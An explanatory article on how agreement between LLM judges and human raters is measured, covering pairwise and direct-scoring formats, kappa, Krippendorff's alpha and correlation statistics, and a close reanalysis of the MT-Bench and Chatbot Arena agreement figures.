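# How closely LLM judges agree with human judges on English evaluation tasks

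## LLM judges, human raters and the metrics they replaced

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to write text by training on a very large body of it. An LLM judge is an LLM used to evaluate answers to a question, usually answers written by other language models. It receives the question and one or more answers, and returns a grade or a preference. Researchers use these verdicts to compare systems, developers use them to check whether a new chatbot improves on the old one, and some use them in training to signal which answers a model should favour.

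LLM judges are now routine in research on text generation. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 checked it against human ratings. For the other 425, any evidence that the judge agreed with humans had to come from other people's measurements on other texts.

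### One judgment from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that gave the practice its name, includes a good example. A user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds on the secondary market (the money supply increases), then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which has had no training as a chat assistant, gives a numbered list that repeats three times, in slightly different words, that the money supply will increase. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA with further training on chatbot conversations, writes short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment.

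GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest model, then receives both conversations, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The standard instruction is to act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. GPT-4 should explain its judgment briefly and end with A, B, or C for a tie, so that a program can extract the verdict. GPT-4 replied that B was more helpful because it was relevant and accurate, while A was repetitive and lacked clear examples.

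Few people would dispute GPT-4's choice of B, but its explanation calls Vicuna's answer accurate despite an error about interest rates. Vicuna wrote that the bond purchases may push mortgage and credit card rates up, when such purchases tend to push them down. Studies of agreement usually compare only the final letter, so they would count this verdict as full agreement with any human who also picked B, whether or not that person had noticed the mistake.

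### Word-overlap metrics

Older automatic metrics compare the wording of an answer with a reference text written by a person. The two best known are BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summarisation. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of word sequences in the candidate text that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of these four shares, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero, and lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than the reference. ROUGE mainly measures the share of the reference's words or word sequences that appear in the candidate.

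Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Friday". The candidate "The committee postponed the vote until Monday" matches six of the seven words but is wrong. "Members will now decide at the end of the week" is a fair paraphrase, but only two of its ten words match, both of them "the", and no two-word sequence matches. Such errors are often tolerable in translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to resemble each other. But word matching doesn't work for the question about bonds and daily life, because a good answer could pick any three examples and phrase them in any way.

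String matching can misgrade even short factual answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested exact matching, which is stricter than word overlap and accepts an answer only if it is identical to a listed one. It rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, or 42%. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones.

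LLM judges have only partly replaced automatic metrics. The survey by Yang and colleagues found that about 95% of papers used some automatic metric, and 81.5% of those on machine translation used BLEU. Researchers still use these metrics partly out of habit and partly because older datasets supply only one reference text per item. The metrics are also free and give the same score every time, neither of which is guaranteed with an LLM judge.

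### Three formats for the verdict

Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to ask an LLM judge for an evaluation, and most later work uses one or a combination of them.

In **pairwise comparison** the judge sees two answers and names the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed, as in the bond example. The argument for it, an old one from psychology, is that people tell two things apart more reliably than they place one thing on a scale. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practising lawyers, who assessed answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers prompted a model to write each answer at one of three levels of quality, so they knew the right order in advance. The lawyers' pairwise choices, pooled for each task, recovered that order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation). Scores from a detailed list of criteria had a correlation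 of 0.150 and took more than twice as long. LLM judges showed the same pattern. On single judgments the gap was much smaller, 0.669 against 0.542 on a measure of how often the better answer won, so much of the advantage seems to come from pooling.

One drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of judgments it requires. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a test of 80 questions needs 3,600 comparisons, and a hundred models would make 4,950 pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that sorting methods that skip most of the pairs are risky, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Judges also show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the total for ten models to 7,200.

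In **direct scoring**, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, for example from 1 to 10. The same test needs 800 calls with this method. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss subtle differences between answers and shift when a newer model replaces the judge.

Whether pairwise comparison or direct scoring is more trustworthy depends on which errors matter most. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the loser to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison, but in only 9% under direct scoring. A separate test used pairs of answers designed to follow their instructions equally well. Judges gave both answers the same direct score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge, but declared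 a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for two small OpenAI models. Their direct scores showed no significant difference between two sets of answers, but in pairwise comparisons they still picked winners, and often changed their pick when asked again.

Some of direct scoring's steadiness may come from failing to distinguish between better and worse answers. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PersEvalBench*, built pairs in which one answer used a customer's history properly and the other contained a deliberate mistake. When judges scored the answers one at a time, the good answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, and nearly all the rest were ties. When they compared the answers side by side, they picked the good one 89.0% of the time. The second figure somewhat overstates how well they would do in practice, because a real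 assistant gives only one answer, with no flawed version to compare it against.

**Reference-guided grading** adds a model answer to the prompt and works with either of the other formats. It matters most for questions with right or wrong answers. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. One assistant gives the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 endorsed $295 and wrote out a sum to support it, although it reached the correct total of $280 when asked the question on its own. The wrong answer in the prompt had apparently misled it. Across ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When the researchers had it solve each problem separately first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

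A judge may wrongly reject a valid answer if the reference is incomplete. In Feng and colleagues' development data of 624 answers, a judge given only a reference list wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list had left out a valid answer. A judge may also overrule the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) swapped correct references for false ones and tested whether judges still graded by the reference they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When a judge overrules the reference, the grade no longer measures what the test's designer asked for, even if refusing a false reference is arguably sensible. *VerifyBench* (2025) tries to prevent this with a sample prompt that tells the judge not to check the answer for itself.

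Many current set-ups use an LLM judge only when simpler methods fail. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), for example, a program first checks the answer to a search question for an exact match, and calls an OpenAI model to judge the answer only if it finds none.

### The people on the other side

"Human ratings" can come from very different kinds of people. The most expert are professionals judging work in their own field. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on real office tasks, used graders from the relevant occupation, and the experts recruited for the project had 14 years of experience on average. Graduate students are a common middle option. Zheng and colleagues used 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and called them "expert-level", a fair description for judging a travel blog post but not for judging legal work. Crowdworkers do small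 paid tasks through online platforms, generally without special training. Ordinary users also provide ratings. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put their own question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the answer they prefer. They are unpaid, and nobody checks the reasons for their votes.

Experts are the most expensive raters. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the lawyers' time for about 3,000 judgments was worth about $48,500, though much of it was donated. In GDPval, a single comparison took over an hour and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, so testing one model took about a working year of expert time.

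Crowdworkers are faster than students and nominally cheaper, but having to exclude many of them can make them more expensive. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers labelled opinions in text for about £0.41 per example and finished each study within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, had to exclude 23 of 41 crowdworkers. This raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, above the $68.75 that local students cost. Careful work also needs more than one rater per item. Feng and colleagues had two people look up the facts behind each of 400 answers and a third settle the 44 on which they disagreed.

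A model's label can cost far less than a human's. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, puts the cost at $0.083 for a human label and about $0.001 for one from GPT-5.2. But the saving is less dependable than the gain in speed. The sentiment study estimates $0.36 per example for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the price of a crowdworker's label.

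### The claim

The case for replacing human raters with LLM judges rests on a 2023 claim by Zheng and colleagues that strong LLM judges agree with humans about as often as humans agree with each other, which was over 80% of the time in both cases. The human figure matters because no judge can fully agree with people who disagree among themselves. Later studies have made the same comparison. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI still does not treat the grader as a full substitute for them.

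"About as often" means little unless the reader knows which statistic was used. A study can count how often the judge and the human pick the same winner, correct that count for chance agreement, or correlate their scores. The same verdicts can show strong agreement on one measure and weak agreement on another. Zheng and colleagues' headline figure, for instance, leaves out ties.

How closely an LLM judge agrees with humans can also depend on which humans do the rating. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one judge's scores for one set of summaries correlate 0.55 with scores from a panel of experts and 0.04 with scores from a panel of crowdworkers.

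The original evidence for the claim was in English, although people who repeat the claim seldom mention the language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) describes LLM judging as the dominant method for many text-generation tasks, "albeit mostly in English". Of 650 papers on LLM judges in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 33 dealt with several languages or with a low-resource language, which has little text available for training models.

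## How agreement between a judge and humans is calculated

The "over 80%" in Zheng and colleagues' claim is a percent agreement, which is the number of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict divided by the number of items compared. When raters may declare a tie, the result depends heavily on which items are counted.

### Percent agreement and ties

Suppose a judge and a human compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Both pick a winner in 60 pairs, and they pick the same one in 51 of those. Both call a tie in 15 pairs, only the judge calls a tie in another 15, and only the human calls a tie in the remaining 10. These verdicts can give three different agreement percentages, depending on how ties are treated.

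| Pairs counted | Calculation | Percent agreement | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | (51 + 15) / 100 | 66% | one third |
| Pairs in which the human named a winner | 51 / 75 | 68% | one third |
| Pairs in which both named a winner | 51 / 60 | 85% | one half |

The last column shows how often a judge would match the human by guessing. This is one time in three with three equally likely options, and one time in two with two.

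The 66% and the 85% also occur in real data. In one part of the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 66% of 1,343 votes with ties included, and on 85% of the 859 votes left after ties were excluded. Excluding ties removed more than a third of the votes, probably the harder ones, since GPT-4, the human rater or both had seen no clear winner. The researchers also counted a verdict as a tie if GPT-4 changed its choice when the order of the answers was swapped, so excluding ties also hid the cases in which position bias decided the outcome.

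Leaving out ties is reasonable when measuring whether two raters who both have a preference prefer the same response. But a developer who wants to know how often the judge will give the same verdict as a person needs the agreement figure that includes ties.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa adjusts percent agreement for the matches that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each label:

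kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Multiplying the shares of items to which the two raters gave each label, then adding up the products, gives the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below that level.

The correction matters most when one label dominates. Say a judge and a human each accept 90 of 100 texts and agree on 86.

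| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Judge rejects | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the texts and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. The low kappa reflects a real weakness, because the judge rejected only three of the ten texts that the human rejected. A judge that accepted everything would agree with this human 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0. If both raters had accepted 50 texts instead of 90, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

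Kappa can also fall to 0 because of the order in which the answers are arranged. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several collections, including RewardBench, which consists of pairs of answers where one is known to be better. Its standard loading procedure always puts the better answer first, so the human label is always "A" and every judge has a kappa of 0, however good it is. When the order was randomised, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

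The same study found a large gap between percent agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot questions. A judge with 85% agreement typically had a kappa of about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it. With a chance level of one third, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.78, and even with a chance level of one half it corresponds to 0.70. The rest of the gap seems to come from ties. Norman and colleagues' percentage leaves out items that the human called a tie, but their kappa appears to include them. Zheng and colleagues' 66% agreement, which includes ties, would give a kappa of 0.49 if the three outcomes were equally common, very close to the 0.48 that Norman and colleagues found.

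Some researchers think kappa understates agreement on skewed data. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement, because kappa can be low when nearly every answer is "no", even if raters almost always agree. Another option is Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human annotators answered "yes" on one criterion in 11.8% of cases. Their kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. For the 100 texts above, AC1 would be 0.83, compared with a kappa of 0.22.

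Both numbers are correct. AC1 stays close to how often two raters match, while kappa depends more on whether they pick out the same unusual cases. If the judge's job is to catch the occasional bad text, the low kappa is a more useful warning than AC1, and reporting that the judge caught three out of ten bad texts is more useful than either.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On a 1977 scale used by Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) in *Judge's Verdict*, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These bands are conventions, and Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no established value of kappa or any similar statistic at which an LLM judge can replace a person.

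### Several raters and graded scores

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave an item the same label, averaged over the items. Expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the ratings.

In a simple example, three raters label four texts as good or bad. All three call one text good and another bad, so every pair of raters agrees on those two. They split two to one on the other two texts, with a majority for "good" on one and "bad" on the other, so only one of the three pairs agrees on each. Observed agreement is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.67. Half of the twelve labels are "good", so expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.33. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, pairs of annotators chose the same answer 72.1% of the time, which gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421.

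Fleiss' kappa is a poor test of one particular rater. If three humans agree well and a judge joins them as a fourth rater, the humans' agreement can keep kappa high despite the judge's mistakes. Han and colleagues avoided this by calculating the judge's kappa with each human separately and averaging the results.

Another weakness is that percent agreement and ordinary kappa treat all disagreements alike, as *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) notes. That is a problem for direct scoring, where 4 against 5 is a much smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of the disagreement into account:

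alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the average distance between pairs of scores in the whole pool. Suppose a human gives four texts the scores 1, 2, 4 and 5. Judge X gives them 2, 2, 4 and 4, and Judge Y gives them 5, 2, 4 and 1. Both judges match the human on two of the four texts and have a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, but X's two errors are one point each, while Y's are four points each because it swaps the scores of the best and worst texts.

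If distance is measured as the squared difference between scores, X's observed disagreement is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Its expected disagreement, the average squared difference in the pool of eight scores, is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.88. Y's observed disagreement is 8 and its expected disagreement is 5.7, so alpha is −0.40. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large errors more heavily, is a similar measure for two raters.

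Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing scores, so people can rate only part of a collection. The researcher has to choose a distance, which sets how much each mismatch between two scores counts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) uses a distance that takes the order of the scores into account for three-point and five-point scales, and one that treats all mismatches alike for yes-or-no labels. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also adapts the distance to each set of ratings. Alphas calculated with different distances are not directly comparable, even for the same scores.

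### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Correlation coefficients measure whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. All three run from −1 to 1.

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. If x is the judge's score, y is the human's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman's rho applies Pearson's correlation formula to ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of items that both raters put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs (if there are no ties).

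Suppose a human scores five texts 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a judge scores them 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Each of the judge's scores is two points higher than the human's, so percent agreement is zero. All three correlations are exactly 1, because adding a constant preserves both the order of the scores and their linear relationship. The judge would pick the same best text as the human, but with a pass mark of 6, it would pass four texts where the human would pass two.

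If a different judge gives the human's scores but swaps the top two, Pearson's r is 0.96, Spearman's rho is 0.90 and Kendall's tau is 0.80. All three values result from the same small mistake, so a tau of 0.80 in one study may represent no worse agreement than a rho of 0.90 in another. Tau is the easiest to interpret. Without ties, a tau of 0.80 means that the raters order 90% of pairs the same way. Pearson's r is the most sensitive to extreme values. When Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, added one distant point to a made-up set of noisy scores, Pearson's r rose to 0.99 while tau was only 0.82.

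Offsets like the two points above also occur in practice. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova et al., 2026), GPT-5.5 and one human expert rated 180 simulated radio messages from 1 to 5. Pearson's r was 0.71 and Spearman's rho 0.67, but the expert's scores were 0.79 points higher on average. The gap was 0.40 points for messages the judge rated highly and 1.44 for those it rated poorly, so adding a constant to the judge's scores would not correct it. The correlations may be too high, because the expert could see the judge's scores while rating.

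A high correlation should therefore come with a check that the scores themselves match. Han and colleagues tested 54 judges that graded answers against a reference, and 36 had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports correlation along with the share of exact matches, the share of scores within one point and the average signed difference between judge and human scores.

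### Tied scores and a narrow range of quality

Ties complicate correlation too, because raters using a five-point scale give many texts the same score. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) used human ratings in which 56% of pairs were tied. Pearson's r needs no special rule for ties. Spearman's rho usually gives tied items the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. Kendall's tau has several versions, and the most common, tau-b, leaves tied pairs out of the numerator and adjusts the denominator to account for them.

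Deutsch and colleagues show that tau-b can give nearly the same value to two metrics that treat ties very differently. In their example, a human gives six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so its only mistake among the 15 pairs is to reverse the last two translations. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to the translations in all six pairs that the human had tied. Their tau-b values are 0.78 and 0.77, and some older versions of tau give the second metric a perfect 1. The researchers propose counting the share of pairs that a metric orders correctly or correctly scores as tied. The first metric then gets 14 out of 15, or 93%, and the second gets 9 out of 15, or 60%.

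If a rater gives every item the same score, all three correlations are undefined, because the formula divides by zero. When researchers calculate a correlation for each question and average the results, they usually leave out the undefined values. Deutsch and colleagues found that rounding a translation metric's scores into a few broad groups raised its average correlation by a large margin, even though the rounded scores carried less information. The rounding made many sets of scores constant, which removed them from the average.

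Correlation is lower when the texts are similar in quality, even if the judge is just as accurate. Suppose a judge's score equals the human's score plus a random error with a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average). If the texts range from terrible to excellent, the human scores might have a variance of 4, and Pearson's r would be √(4/5) = 0.89. If the texts are all fairly good, the human scores might have a variance of only 0.25, and the same errors would give an r of √(0.25/1.25) = 0.45. Rank correlations also fall, because small errors can easily reorder texts of similar quality.

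Correlation depends partly on how much the scores vary. In the air traffic study, the correlation for callsigns, the codes that identify aircraft, was only 0.35, but the average callsign scores were 4.43 and 4.86 out of 5, so there was little variation. Ghazanfari and colleagues included many poor messages to test whether the human would reject what the judge rejected, which can produce a higher correlation than a random sample of messages would.

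### From single items to whole systems

Developers often want to know which of several models is best, so they average the judge's scores for each model and compare the averages. Agreement with humans on these averages, called system-level agreement, can be far higher than agreement on individual items, because random errors cancel out.

Suppose the judge's score and the human's score are each the sum of the system's quality, which has a variance of 0.05 across systems, and noise, which has a variance of 0.95. If the noise is independent between the raters and from one output to the next, the correlation between their scores is the shared variance divided by the total variance. On single outputs that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.05. Averaging 100 outputs per system cuts the variance of the noise to 0.0095 and raises the correlation to 0.05 / 0.0595 = 0.84. With 1,000 outputs it would be 0.98.

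Averaging over many outputs cancels out errors only if they are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the judge also favours some systems for reasons unrelated to quality, perhaps because their style resembles its own, and this favouritism has a variance of 0.05 across systems. The item-level correlation is still about 0.05, so the problem isn't noticeable there. But the correlation after 100 outputs falls from 0.84 to 0.62, and no number of outputs can raise it above 0.71.

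Agreement improves if the human has exactly the same bias. For instance, if both prefer longer answers to the same degree, the correlation after 100 outputs would be 0.91, although both would partly be ranking the systems by length. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that humans and judges may appear to agree because similar biases affect both.

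Repeating the judgment does not remove a systematic error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* notes that a preference for the first answer can remain after averaging over repeated trials. In Norman and colleagues' study, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again, with a reliability of 0.992, but favoured one position about 69% of the time. Adding more judges may not help much, because they can share a preference for long or formal answers and so make the same errors, as *CARE* (2026) points out. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, LLM judges placed every LLM-based system above a set of benchmark rankings, although human judges had placed the benchmark rankings higher.

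Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement on both individual votes and system rankings, using the same data. Five recent models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. The median kappa with the human votes was only 0.22, partly because the researchers had removed human ties but allowed judges to declare them, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. At the system level, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. The researchers had predicted a median above 0.8.

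Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 0.30 but a tau of 0.89, which fits with item-level errors largely canceling out. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17. On 16 of 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, its verdicts failed to settle on the same winner at any sample size tested, up to 100 comparisons.

Han and Kim also found that three judges all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, but each comparison had only one human vote, and three good judges would also all disagree with an odd human choice. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

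"Item-level" correlation can be calculated in several ways. A researcher can pool the outputs of all systems, correlate the scores of different systems on each question and average over questions, or correlate the scores of one system across questions and average over systems. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined these three options and system-level correlation with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients. On a set of news summaries, no two of the twelve combinations ranked 32 evaluation metrics in the same order. Changing the grouping made more difference than changing the coefficient.

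### Choosing and reporting a statistic

The right statistic depends on what people will do with the verdicts.

| Use of the judge | Main statistic | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers | Cohen's kappa, ties kept | Percent agreement with and without ties |
| Accepting or rejecting texts | Cohen's kappa | Share of the human's rejections that the judge catches |
| Giving scores that count in themselves, as with a pass mark | Krippendorff's alpha or weighted kappa | Average signed difference |
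| Ranking answers to the same question | Kendall's tau or pairwise accuracy with credit for ties, per question | How often each rater gives tied scores |
| Ranking whole systems | Kendall's tau at system level | Number of systems and outputs; a check for favouritism |

Studies that cover several tasks may need more than one statistic. Bavaresco and colleagues compared judges with humans on 20 datasets, using Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's rho for graded scores. These statistics suit the data, but a kappa of 0.5 on one dataset and a rho of 0.5 on another do not mean that the judge did equally well on both.

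For others to interpret an agreement figure, researchers have to report the statistic and its version, the level of aggregation, and the number of items and systems. They should also give the share of each label or the spread of the scores, and explain how they chose the sample and how they handled ties, verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, and missing or unusable replies. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid replies with random ones, which tends to lower agreement. Leaving them out would have made a judge that often refuses to answer look better.

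The human judgments need to be described in the same detail. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* argues that an agreement figure must name the panel of humans behind it. Readers also need to know whether the human reference is one person's score or an average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, single annotators' grades had an alpha of 0.571, below Krippendorff's own standard for reliability, while the averages of whole panels had a reliability of 0.802 on a related measure. The report should also give the agreement among the humans, calculated in the same way.

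## Choosing the better of two chatbot answers: the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena study

The "over 80%" figure comes from two sets of human votes that Zheng and colleagues gathered in the first half of 2023. For MT-Bench, they wrote the questions and paid people to vote on the answers. For Chatbot Arena, they used votes from visitors to the public site. Their main judge was GPT-4, and they also tested its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model.

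### Questions, models and raters

MT-Bench has 80 questions in English, ten each on writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which each sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for the x at which f(x) = 0. (The first answer is 0, which gives away the second.)

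Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They form 15 pairs of models, so each of the two turns produced 1,200 pairs of answers. The LLM judges compared every pair of answers. The 58 human raters each judged answers to at least 20 questions and cast about 3,000 votes in total, so most pairs of answers received at most two human votes.

The raters came from more than ten universities and earned $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Their instructions were similar to GPT-4's prompt, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions, and on some maths and reasoning questions they could see a reference solution.

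When judging follow-up answers, GPT-4 sometimes confused the two assistants' earlier answers if the researchers gave it the two turns in separate prompts. In one case, a user had asked for five artworks to turn into activities for children, then for a detailed plan for the second one. One assistant planned an activity around Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, which was second on its own list. GPT-4 marked it down for not choosing the *Mona Lisa*, which was second on the other assistant's list. The researchers greatly reduced such mistakes by putting both full conversations into one prompt.

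For the Arena comparison, Zheng and colleagues drew 3,000 single-turn votes at random from the site's first 30,000. The sample covered nine models and came from 2,114 internet addresses. They give no breakdown by language, but LMSYS, the group that ran the site, reported that most prompts in its first weeks were in English (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a later paper on the project, reports that 77% of about 240,000 votes up to January 2024 were on English conversations and 5% on Chinese ones. If the sample was similar, about 700 of its votes were on non-English conversations, so the Arena result is mostly but not entirely about English. The English share has since dropped to slightly more than half, according to Arena (2025), the site's operator.

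### Order swaps, ties and the two setups

When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's and Vicuna's explanations of business etiquette in Japan, it rated whichever came first as more detailed. To keep such verdicts from counting as wins, Zheng and colleagues ran every pairwise comparison in both orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 chose it both times, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. They could instead have asked once with the answers in random order, which evens out position bias over many comparisons, but each single verdict could still be affected by it.

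A tie from GPT-4 can therefore mean either that it rated the answers equal or that its choice depended on their order. Human raters saw each pair only once, so all their ties were deliberate, but any position bias they had went undetected.

The researchers report agreement in two setups. The first includes ties, and the second includes only votes in which both judges named a winner. To make the two comparable, the table below also gives each percentage rescaled with the kappa formula, assuming chance agreement of one third in the first setup and one half in the second.

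| Comparison | With ties | Rescaled | Without ties | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn: GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench, first turn: two humans | 63% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.62 |
| MT-Bench, second turn: GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench, second turn: two humans | 67% | 0.51 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Arena: GPT-4 and the voter | 64% | 0.46 | 87% | 0.74 |

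After rescaling, agreement is still much better without ties, so the higher chance level can't explain the difference. The published percentages give rough counts for the 1,343 first-turn votes. GPT-4 and the human chose the same winner about 730 times and both called a tie about 155 times. They chose opposite winners about 130 times, or in about 10% of votes, compared with about 13% between two humans. In the other 330 or so votes, which account for most of the disagreement, one named a winner and the other called a tie.

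The comparison with human agreement uses fewer votes than the size of the study suggests. Each Arena conversation had only one voter, so the Arena data can't show how often two voters would agree. On MT-Bench, the 81% agreement between humans comes from 479 pairs of votes. GPT-4's four-point lead on the first turn is a little under twice its standard error, even if all the votes were independent, so it could be due to chance. With ties included, GPT-4 leads by three points on the first turn and trails by one on the second. It is fair to say that GPT-4 agrees with humans about as often as humans agree with each other, but not that it agrees more often.

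Leaving out ties also makes weaker judges look nearly as good as GPT-4. On the Arena votes without ties, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with voters 83% and 84% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4. With ties included, agreement fell to 54% for GPT-3.5, 53% for Claude-v1 and 64% for GPT-4. The weaker models' verdicts changed more often when the order of the answers was swapped, so the swap protocol turned more of them into ties. Claude-v1 and the voter both picked a winner in only 1,475 of 3,062 cases, compared with 1,944 of 3,066 for GPT-4 and the voter.

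Zheng and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could change people's minds. When an MT-Bench rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, they showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. But the raters saw no argument for their original choice, and those who had agreed with GPT-4 saw no argument against theirs, so the result could equally be due to persuasion. The researchers don't say whether they included changed votes in the agreement figures, which would have raised the figures.

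### How a judge can agree with humans more than they agree with each other

Zheng and colleagues give an example of why humans can agree with each other less often than a judge agrees with them. Three people vote A, A and B on the same question. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so agreement among the humans is 1/3. A judge that votes A matches two of the three people, so its agreement with humans is 2/3. A judge that votes B matches one, so its agreement is 1/3, the same as among the humans.

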